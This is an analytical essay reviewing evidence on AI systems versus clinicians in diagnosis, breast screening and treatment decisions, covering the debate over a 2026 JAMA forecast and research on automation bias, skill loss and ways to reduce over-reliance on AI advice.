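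The marking scheme gave credit for good ideas and did not penalise bad ones, which rewards long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, GPT-4's benefit to the doctors fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but most of the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this. In a separate analysis, 7.7% of the responses from doctors with GPT-4 could have led to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the responses from the other group.

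Treatment decisions are also hard to mark because the right choice depends on the patient. The paper gives the example of a scan that happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be right for someone who is unlikely to come back. A patient who dreads invasive procedures might have a different kind of scan first, and one who is already near the end of life might only need occasional scans. A vignette can include such facts, but then whoever is being tested doesn't have to discover them.

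In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors would do better with a system built for collaboration. They reused the vignettes and marking scheme from Goh's trial but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The clinician and GPT-4 each analysed the case, and GPT-4 then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, the 43 who gave their own analysis first scored 75% before consulting GPT-4 and 82% afterwards. The other 27, who saw GPT-4's analysis first, scored 85%.

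GPT-4 alone still had the highest average, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was small and could have been due to chance. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since Goh's trial to the customised system, because both trials used GPT-4 and it scored about the same on its own in each. That is plausible, but the trials tested different doctors, and those in the later trial may have had more practice with chatbots.

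The 43 clinicians who went first were also scored before and after consulting GPT-4. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found a design flaw. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when clinicians entered their answers first, its analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. A system influenced by the doctor's ideas is less likely to catch her mistakes, so a hospital that wants two independent opinions should withhold the doctor's answer until the system has produced its own.

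The last row of the table is from a study of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department, which Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard published in Science. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model received the notes a nurse makes when a patient arrives. It got the diagnosis right or very nearly right for about 51 of the patients, compared with 42 and 38 for two experienced doctors.

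Real notes are a better test than vignettes because nobody has edited them for the reader. But the two doctors worked from the records and had not examined the patients, so they lacked the contextual information that is supposed to be the clinician's advantage. The emergency test also didn't include doctors who used the model. A doctor who saw the model's answer might have outperformed the model by combining that answer with her own, or she might have rejected it when it was right.

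### How radiologists weigh the system's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz asked 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. For some X-rays, the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the estimates improved their accuracy when the system was confident and reduced it when the system was uncertain.

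One reason was that the radiologists gave the system's estimates too little weight compared with their own. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 10% of patients, a patient whom only the system had flagged had a 20% chance of disease. If the doctor assumed the system was no more accurate than she was, her negative opinion would cancel out its positive result and leave her estimate at 10%. With a treatment threshold of 15%, she would send home all 90 patients whom only the system had flagged, including 18 who had the disease.

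The radiologists also treated the system's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. This can make a doctor overconfident when the two agree. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually best for either the system or an unaided radiologist to decide each case. Radiologists would then have full control over some cases and no say in others.

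Their results also give the clinician some support. The patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, and this system did not use it. When a system lacks the history, there is good reason to have a radiologist read the cases where the history matters.

### Trials in real care

The largest trials with patients have been in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI, a trial led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard reading or to screening with an AI system that scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The system also marked suspicious areas to guide them. Radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

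Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often aggressive. The final results, published in The Lancet in 2026, showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that screening with AI missed many more dangerous cancers than standard screening.

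MASAI strongly supports using AI in screening, but it provides little evidence for or against the fourth premise, because radiologists made the final decision in both groups. Nobody knows how the women would have fared if the system had decided alone.

An earlier Swedish study allows a partial comparison. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The mammograms flagged by the system led to 246 cancer diagnoses, those flagged by either radiologist led to 250, and those flagged by the system or one radiologist led to 261.

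Adding a radiologist to the system therefore found 15 more cancers, but also created more mammograms to discuss. At that stage the radiologist could flag additional mammograms but could not dismiss any that the system had flagged. This suggests a limited version of the last word, in which a clinician can flag a case the system has missed but needs a colleague's agreement to dismiss one it has flagged. Even the figure of 246 depended on radiologists, because they made the final decision about every woman the system had flagged.

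Language models have had fewer tests in ordinary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, describes one of the largest, conducted by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, checked clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for possibly serious mistakes. The clinician could change the plan or leave it alone.

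The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When the researchers later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever care they get, so even a large improvement in care may barely change this measure. PATH, a non-profit health organisation, has since set up a randomised trial with Penda that focuses on how patients fare.

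Penda's clinicians always made the final decision, so the study shows that a warning can help them but not that their decisions were better than the system's. The clearest evidence on that question from real patients comes from a study by Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025), which Sensible Medicine discussed. They examined online visits to an American urgent care service for problems such as coughs and urinary infections. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and recommended what to do, and a physician then spoke to the patient and made the decision.

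Expert physicians later rated the system's recommendation as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physician's decision as optimal in 67%. They preferred the system's recommendation in 21% of visits and the physician's decision in 11%, and considered the two equally good in the rest.

This seems to count against the fourth premise, since physicians who departed from the system had to be right more than half the time to improve on it. But the experts knew which advice came from the system, and nobody recorded whether the physicians had looked at that advice before deciding. The researchers also included only visits in which the system's confidence was high enough for it to make a recommendation, and they compared opinions about the care rather than patients' outcomes.

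### The forecast in JAMA

In their August 2026 essay in JAMA, Emanuel and his co-authors used evidence like this to forecast that, by 2030, AI working alone will probably outperform doctors who use it and be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows. They reason that AI systems already match or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases, and that doctors who correct a better system tend to make its results worse.

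Some of the authors could profit if they are right. Emanuel wrote the essay with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and two AI investors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. Vinod was an early backer of OpenAI, and Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Vinod has also invested in Curai. The company uses AI to treat patients but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases (TecnoAndroid, *IA autonoma in medicina*), so rules that let AI act alone could lower its costs. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare (The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*).

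These interests are a reason to check how well the evidence supports the forecast, though they don't make it wrong. Medical Economics lists several of the studies the essay cites. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. On 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as doctors, and its tests cost less, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, books or the internet. Both studies compared AI alone with doctors alone.

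The example closest to ordinary care is a 2023 trial in which a voice assistant helped people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients using it reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted the dose. But the trial had only 32 patients, and the assistant followed a standard dosing protocol. It probably did better mainly because it could check on patients every day, which no physician has time to do.

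The authors base their claim that doctors make a better system worse on Vaccaro's meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics, the review found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. This doesn't show that the teams did worse. If they did exactly as well as the AI, patients would lose nothing by having a doctor in charge, and the fourth premise would be true.

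The authors attribute part of the expected harm to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. About three-quarters of studies of this tendency have found it, and it is strongest in highly trained experts. The radiologists in Agarwal's study behaved in much the same way. The authors also fear that doctors' skills will decline as they rely more on AI.

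Emanuel gave Southwick an extreme case, a system that is right 99.9% of the time. It would make one mistake in 1,000 cases, so a doctor who overrode it in ten of them would introduce nine errors even if she caught the one mistake. The arithmetic is correct, but none of the systems in these trials comes close to that accuracy. GPT-4 averaged 87% on Everett's vignettes, and o1-preview missed the diagnosis for a third of the Boston patients.

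### Replies from doctors

John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some did not support the authors' thesis, TecnoAndroid reports. He also told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which he called an art. The objection about evidence is stronger, because even if medicine is much more than diagnosis, a hospital could let a system make certain diagnoses and leave everything else to doctors.

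The cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar point on X, writing that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven". Emanuel largely accepts this. He told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical care, and he blamed the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules for AI that acts alone. That may well explain why the evidence is missing, but any forecast still has to be made without it.

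Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied in the essay *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agreed with more of the JAMA argument than Whyte did. He wrote that AI will often make better decisions than doctors when somebody has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. But he doubted that AI could reliably get those facts from patients, who often don't know which of their symptoms matter.

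The doorman in Wachter's title stands for work that is easy to overlook. Besides opening the door, the doorman of an apartment building takes in parcels, feeds residents' pets and listens to their complaints. An owner who overlooks this work may replace him with an automatic door, and the residents then lose that help. Wachter thinks doctors likewise do more than diagnose and prescribe, for instance when they break bad news or help a patient reach a decision.

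The doorman argument is a good reason to keep doctors, but a much weaker reason to let them overrule the system. A doctor can tell a patient they have cancer without having made the diagnosis. The argument supports giving doctors the last word only when the overlooked work changes which decision is right, as when a doctor learns in conversation that a patient would rather avoid surgery.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad also thought it entirely possible that AI would outperform doctors at some decisions, and that doctors who overrode it would do harm. He found the argument about human contact fairly weak. He suggested that an oncologist may spend only about 5% of the week discussing end-of-life care, and that a nurse with a good bedside manner could have many of those conversations. He also defended the authors over their financial interests, arguing that most essays in JAMA come from people who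 profit from what they recommend.

Prasad's main complaint was that arguing about the future wastes time when doctors have to decide what to do in the clinic tomorrow. This is too dismissive, because some decisions depend on a forecast. Someone who starts medical school now will not practise independently until well after 2030, so her teachers must guess which skills she will need.

In a comment published with Prasad's post, the commenter raises a more serious objection than Prasad's own. The commenter argues that in nearly every study in which a model outperforms doctors, a human expert has first checked and edited the case, so the facts are already complete and true and doctors have little to add. In real care, the record may be wrong, and the doctor may be the only person trying to check it. The commenter cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted a false detail in clinical material,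 and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of outputs.

The comment also cites Paul Hager and colleagues (2024), who tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal conditions. The models did much worse when they had to request examination findings and test results themselves. But the models were versions of Llama 2, from 2023, and later models are far better at gathering information step by step. The comment adds that AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients, scored only 56% on 100 real patients, but it doesn't say how doctors did on the same patients.

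### The authors' answer

Emanuel and Baker-Butler responded to Wachter in September, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They first criticized the study he had used to show that AI struggles to learn the facts from patients. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford had given about 1,300 members of the public a written medical scenario and asked them to consult a chatbot. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario, but people who chatted with them named one in fewer than 35%.

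Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the study's participants were describing somebody else's illness. Someone who reads that a patient has the worst headache of her life may type "bad headache", whereas the patient would say how terrible it was. This criticism is fair, but they go too far in saying that the problem wouldn't arise if patients talked to the system directly. Real patients also leave out symptoms, because they are embarrassed or don't realise the symptoms are related.

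Their second piece of evidence is AMIE. In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the physicians in the study. For taking drug histories, the figures were 68% and 45%. These results count against the idea that only a person can take a good history. But the consultations took place by typed chat, which suits a language model much better than a doctor, and the patients were actors who had learned the conditions they were portraying.

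They put the most weight on Zeltzer's study because its patients were real and the system had questioned them itself. The study answers Wachter's worry for common complaints at an online clinic. They also stress that the physicians did worse than the system despite having access to its recommendations. But nobody knows whether the physicians read those recommendations, so the study can't show that they rejected good advice.

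Finally, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject the comparison between doctors and doormen, because doormen don't kill anyone by staying in their jobs. They say doctors in the United States make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and prescribe drugs listed as unsuitable for older people to between 15% and 35% of elderly patients living outside institutions. They compare doctors who supervise AI to people who insist on driving when a self-driving car would be safer.

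Those figures show that doctors' mistakes are common and costly, which is a strong reason to test the alternatives. They don't show how many of those mistakes AI would have avoided or how many new ones it would have made. Some of the listed drugs are also right for particular patients. The driving comparison assumes that the self-driving car is safer, but the two sides disagree about whether the medical equivalent is.

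Wachter let Emanuel and Baker-Butler's answer end the exchange, but he restated his own position when he published it. He now expects AI to learn to extract the important facts from a messy real case, which many doctors had thought only people could do. He still thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler underrate the other things doctors do and how much patients will keep valuing them.

### What the results support, task by task

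The fourth premise is weakest for diagnosis from written information. In both diagnostic trials, GPT-4 alone did at least as well as doctors who used it, and in one it did much better. Doctors who diagnose from written information, for example when advising from a patient's notes, should need a specific reason to reject a well-tested system's diagnosis. The trials don't justify removing the doctor from the examination room, because they didn't measure what the doctor might learn there.

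In breast screening, a radiologist who can add to an AI system's findings seems to catch some cancers that the system misses. Nobody has measured in a large trial what happens to patients when radiologists can't dismiss the AI's alarms. Until then, the safest reading of the Swedish results is that they support replacing one of two readers with AI, but not both.

AI has taken patient histories very well in simulation and reasonably well in one online clinic, but no one yet knows whether it can do the same for a confused 80-year-old in an emergency department. Adjusting a drug dose by a fixed protocol is a better task for AI to do alone, because the next blood test shows the result of each change and a mistake is usually easy to correct.

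The results on choosing a treatment are mixed. Zeltzer's reviewers preferred the system's advice for minor complaints, while doctors who used GPT-4 on harder cases scored within a point of GPT-4 alone. Neither study followed patients long enough to show who had chosen better. A decision like Dr Parker's, where either choice carries a serious danger, is more like the harder cases than the minor complaints.

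The forecast for 2030 depends on doctors as well as AI, because it concerns the gap between AI alone and doctors who use it. That gap was 16 points in the first diagnostic trial and two to five points in the second, although the underlying model in both was GPT-4. If better ways of working together continue to help, doctors could keep pace with improving systems for some time. The gap will also close if doctors learn to accept whatever the system recommends, but only because they will no longer overrule it.

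## Automation bias: what happens when clinicians follow the system

If doctors accepted everything an AI system recommended, they would do exactly as well as the system and catch none of its mistakes. The fifth premise of the argument for the clinician is that clinicians judge for themselves instead of merely approving the output. The main reason to doubt this premise is research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

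### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means they rely on the system's output when they should be checking the facts.

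A clinician makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants and drugs for irregular heartbeats.

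An error of omission happens when a clinician misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI.

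Omissions may be harder to guard against, because the screen shows nothing to question. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### Complacency, bad luck and aversion

Complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to multitasking, when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If Dr Parker were treating four patients and never looked at how PE-TER had read the scan, she would be complacent. But she could also study its recommendation carefully and abandon a sound objection because of it, which would be automation bias without complacency. The two often occur together, but a lighter workload would reduce complacency more than automation bias.

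A doctor who follows a system that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily biased. If the system is right in 95 of 100 similar cases and she has no evidence against its advice in any of them, following it every time will lead to five mistakes, but she would probably make more by relying on her own judgement. Whether she was biased depends on what she knew or could easily have checked.

Experiments can count an error as automation bias even when the AI did not cause it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainees read breast images, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees would presumably have made the same mistake without any suggestion, and only a comparison with unaided readings can show how many.

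Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, is rejecting good advice because it comes from an algorithm. The same person can show both. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the system's estimates too little weight on average, yet those estimates still misled them when the system was uncertain. A doctor who makes both mistakes needs help telling good advice from bad, and asking her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, won't help her do that.

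### Why a trial needs both right and wrong advice

The table shows the percentage of cases that each of three hypothetical, equally skilled doctors would get right. Working alone, each would be right in 80% of the cases the system gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, which tend to be harder. One doctor ignores the system, one copies it, and one checks its output and often notices when it is wrong.

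| | System always right | System always wrong | System wrong in one case in five | System wrong in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 80 | 40 | 72 | 60 |
| Copies the system | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Checks the system | 95 | 35 | 83 | 65 |

A trial has to mix right and wrong advice to show that the doctor who checks does best. Copying the system would look best if its advice were always right, and ignoring it would look best if its advice were always wrong. The doctor who checks still has some automation bias, because wrong advice lowers her score from 40 to 35, but right advice raises it by much more.

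Copying the system's advice gives better results than ignoring it when the advice is wrong in one case in five, but not when it is wrong in half. Researchers who plant errors in the advice usually plant many, so that they can measure the effect of wrong advice with few participants.

### Radiologists and false suggestions

For many years researchers paid little attention to wrong advice from decision support systems. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, focusing on healthcare. Most research showed that clinicians performed better overall with decision support, but people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. For example, if a system prevents 100 mistakes and causes 20, a study that reports only the net reduction of 80 does not reveal the 20 new mistakes.

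Dratsch and colleagues tested directly for such mistakes in an experiment published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each image but presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

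| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm, because the first column includes whatever the radiologists gained from good advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how they would have scored without one. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients.

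In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. The AI falsely marked an aneurysm on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

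The experts may have resisted here because they could inspect the marked spot, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up an impression of the whole image. But each group had only 30 readings, so the difference between the two studies may be partly due to chance.

Advice from people can cause the same problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so a second doctor who hears the first one's diagnosis too early faces much the same risk.

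### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes one of the few randomised trials with a language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with their usual reference sources.

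The researchers offered half of the physicians recommendations without errors. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
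|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the scores cover all six cases, and the second group had good advice in three of them. If that group matched the first group's 90.5% on those three, its overall score of 76.1% means it chose the right diagnosis in about 61.7% of the cases with planted errors. On that assumption, wrong advice lowered these physicians' accuracy by nearly 29 percentage points, though they still got most of the affected cases right.

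According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors because they never saw them. The effect on those who did consult it was probably larger than the averages suggest.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice. It does show that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, which would be true of any adviser they took seriously.

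A 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, reports a more alarming result. According to Hudes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, 225 physicians received written cases about critically ill patients with brain injuries or disease, along with AI advice. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time otherwise. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Physicians still avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, so doctors can evidently reject bad advice without suspecting tampering.

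### Learning from what happens to patients

In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover a system's mistakes by seeing how their patients fare. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI system had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

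Patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for each group. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
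| Drug works, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug much more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive" and thought it worked better for them. As a result, many patients with the other label in the first experiment went without a useful drug.

By following the labels, the physicians deprived themselves of the evidence that the labels were wrong, which probably explains why they didn't learn. In the first experiment they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw what happened without it in only three. Their rating of 69.5 is very close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many of them may have been judging how often treated patients got better rather than how much difference the drug made. They left about 13 of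 the other patients untreated, which allowed a fairer comparison, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse this way. They left about 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and roughly 13 of those would have recovered anyway, yet they still thought the drug was moderately effective. This part of the mistake may have little to do with AI, since people often credit a treatment when most patients recover. The labels' influence shows in the gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

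Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have had good reason to rely on the system. They knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is reasonable for how the physicians treated the first few patients, but less so for the ratings they gave after seeing all 60.

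The experiment is very different from hospital practice, where a doctor knows much more about each patient and waits much longer for results. But the lack of a comparison is a problem there too. The American radiologists who used a clot detector dismissed fewer of its flags over time, perhaps because they had learned that it was usually right. Yet a radiologist who accepts a false flag rarely finds out, because the patient takes anticoagulants and the next scan is clear.

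Clinicians may also be poor judges of their own reliance on AI. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' attitudes to AI and their beliefs about the system's reliability had no detectable effect on whom they treated. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 trial in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI were associated with the AI misleading them. In interviews, the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

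### False confirmation

The trials with planted errors focus on doctors who adopt a wrong answer from the system. The system can also do harm by agreeing with a doctor's own mistake. This false confirmation does not change her diagnosis, but it may lead her to stop looking for the right one.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a pulled muscle but puts the chance of a clot at 10%, and she would order a scan for any chance above 5%. A system with 90% sensitivity and specificity then reports no clot. If its errors are independent of hers, the chance falls to about 1.2%, and she can reasonably cancel the scan. But if the system has read "pulled muscle" in her notes and repeated it, its report adds no information, so the chance is still 10% and she should order the scan.

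When clinicians entered their diagnoses first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis often included all of them. The system can also influence the clinician. A doctor who reads its output before examining the patient may find what it led her to expect. Her agreement then looks like a second opinion in the record, although it partly repeats the system's.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* shows how AI can change a clinician's confidence without changing the diagnosis. Radiology trainees read mammograms, saw an AI system's output and could then revise both their rating and their confidence in it. When they changed a rating, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted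 the AI more than their first judgement. Some of the extra confidence was probably justified, since agreement with a good system is evidence that a rating is correct. But a study that counts only changed diagnoses would miss cases where the extra confidence was unjustified.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to recognise errors, and relying on AI could weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In randomised trials, software that highlights possible growths during the procedure has helped doctors find more adenomas. In one trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software, compared with 40.4% without it.

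Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it into routine colonoscopy. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies performed without AI (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of these 648 patients.

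Sánchez calls this an early signal, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and the rate may have changed with the season or for other reasons. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

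Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and so searched less carefully when it was off. Experienced doctors seem unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. A change in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but three months of data can't show whether the change lasts.

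The result matters most where doctors are supposed to back up the software, because the fifth premise requires clinicians who can still find what the system misses. A hospital that tests them only with the software on won't know whether they can. If the software always worked, patients might be better off overall even with less skilful doctors, just as most people are no worse off for being slow at long division.

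### Do warnings help?

General warnings that an AI system is unreliable seem to achieve little, and a doctor can't tell from them which outputs to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested nudges meant to reduce automation bias. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had AI training, along with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a green, amber or red light. Each rating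 was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (Qazi and colleagues put the plausible range at 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the published summary doesn't give separate results for the sound and flawed recommendations, so the cues could have helped physicians reject bad advice or encouraged them to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark score from that of the lights.

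The method may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. Three other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher inserts into ChatGPT's answer. But if ChatGPT makes an error because the case is misleading, the other models may well make it too and turn the light green. A doctor who had learned to rely on the light would then be more likely to accept the error than before.

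### Explanations, training and judging first

Explanations are meant to let doctors catch errors by following the system's reasoning, but the evidence that they do so is mixed. In a study led by Jabbour, predictions from a deliberately biased AI model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). One reason may be that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and they don't show how the model actually reached it.

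The format of an explanation also seems to matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with a language model's help. Their accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they were more likely to follow wrong advice.

The radiology experiment suggests that a list of possible diagnoses can also mislead readers, perhaps because a wrong diagnosis seems more credible among several plausible ones. This finding is useful because a list sounds safer, and researchers in a heart-trace study described by Janhonen and colleagues recommended offering one to keep readers alert. Whether lists also mislead people reading heart traces remains to be tested.

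Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but there is little evidence about how well it works. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a 20-hour course, and wrong advice still misled many of them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether physicians without the course would have done worse. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians who received advice about X-rays, suggests introducing doctors to a system with test cases that reveal its strengths and weaknesses, though the study describes how to do this as an open question. Test cases are more likely to help than a general lecture because they would teach doctors when to be suspicious.

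Pilots provide some indirect evidence. According to *Check the box!*, people in a flight simulator did better after being told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system. Making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias. Crews were as prone to it as individuals.

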